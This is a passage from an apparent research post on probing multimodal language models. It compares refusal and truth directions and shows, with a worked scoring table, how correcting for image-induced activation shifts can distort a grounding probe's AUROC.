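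One average may not be enough to correct the displacement, because pictures could move some statements' activations differently from others. Something similar happened in fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, where the concept shift vectors varied in how uniform they were.

The choice of a neutral image is harder for truth as well. A plain coloured image is neutral with regard to danger, but it makes "There is a dog in the picture" false and "There is no dog in the picture" true. Suppose a perfect grounding probe gives correct claims a score of 2 and incorrect ones −2. Correcting each claim separately means subtracting its score with a blank image, which is −2 for the first sentence and 2 for the second:

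| Claim | Picture | Original score | Score with a blank image | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Dog | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| There is a dog | No dog | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| There is no dog | No dog | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| There is no dog | Dog | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The correction ties a correct claim with an incorrect one, which lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.875. Subtracting a single average over both sentences would avoid this, because their scores with the blank image cancel out. For truth, the neutral inputs must therefore balance correct and incorrect claims, which wasn't necessary for refusal.

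Refusal directions may also be less stable than truth directions during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal directions transferred much less well than truth directions from the base version to the chat version. We can't tell from the studies with pictures whether multimodal training has the same effect, because the researchers extracted the refusal directions after that training.

The largest difference is that a dangerous request remains dangerous when part of it moves from words into a picture, so a direction for danger can apply to both versions. To judge a claim such as "The banana is yellow", the model has to compare it with the picture, and undoing the displacement won't help if it hasn't done so.
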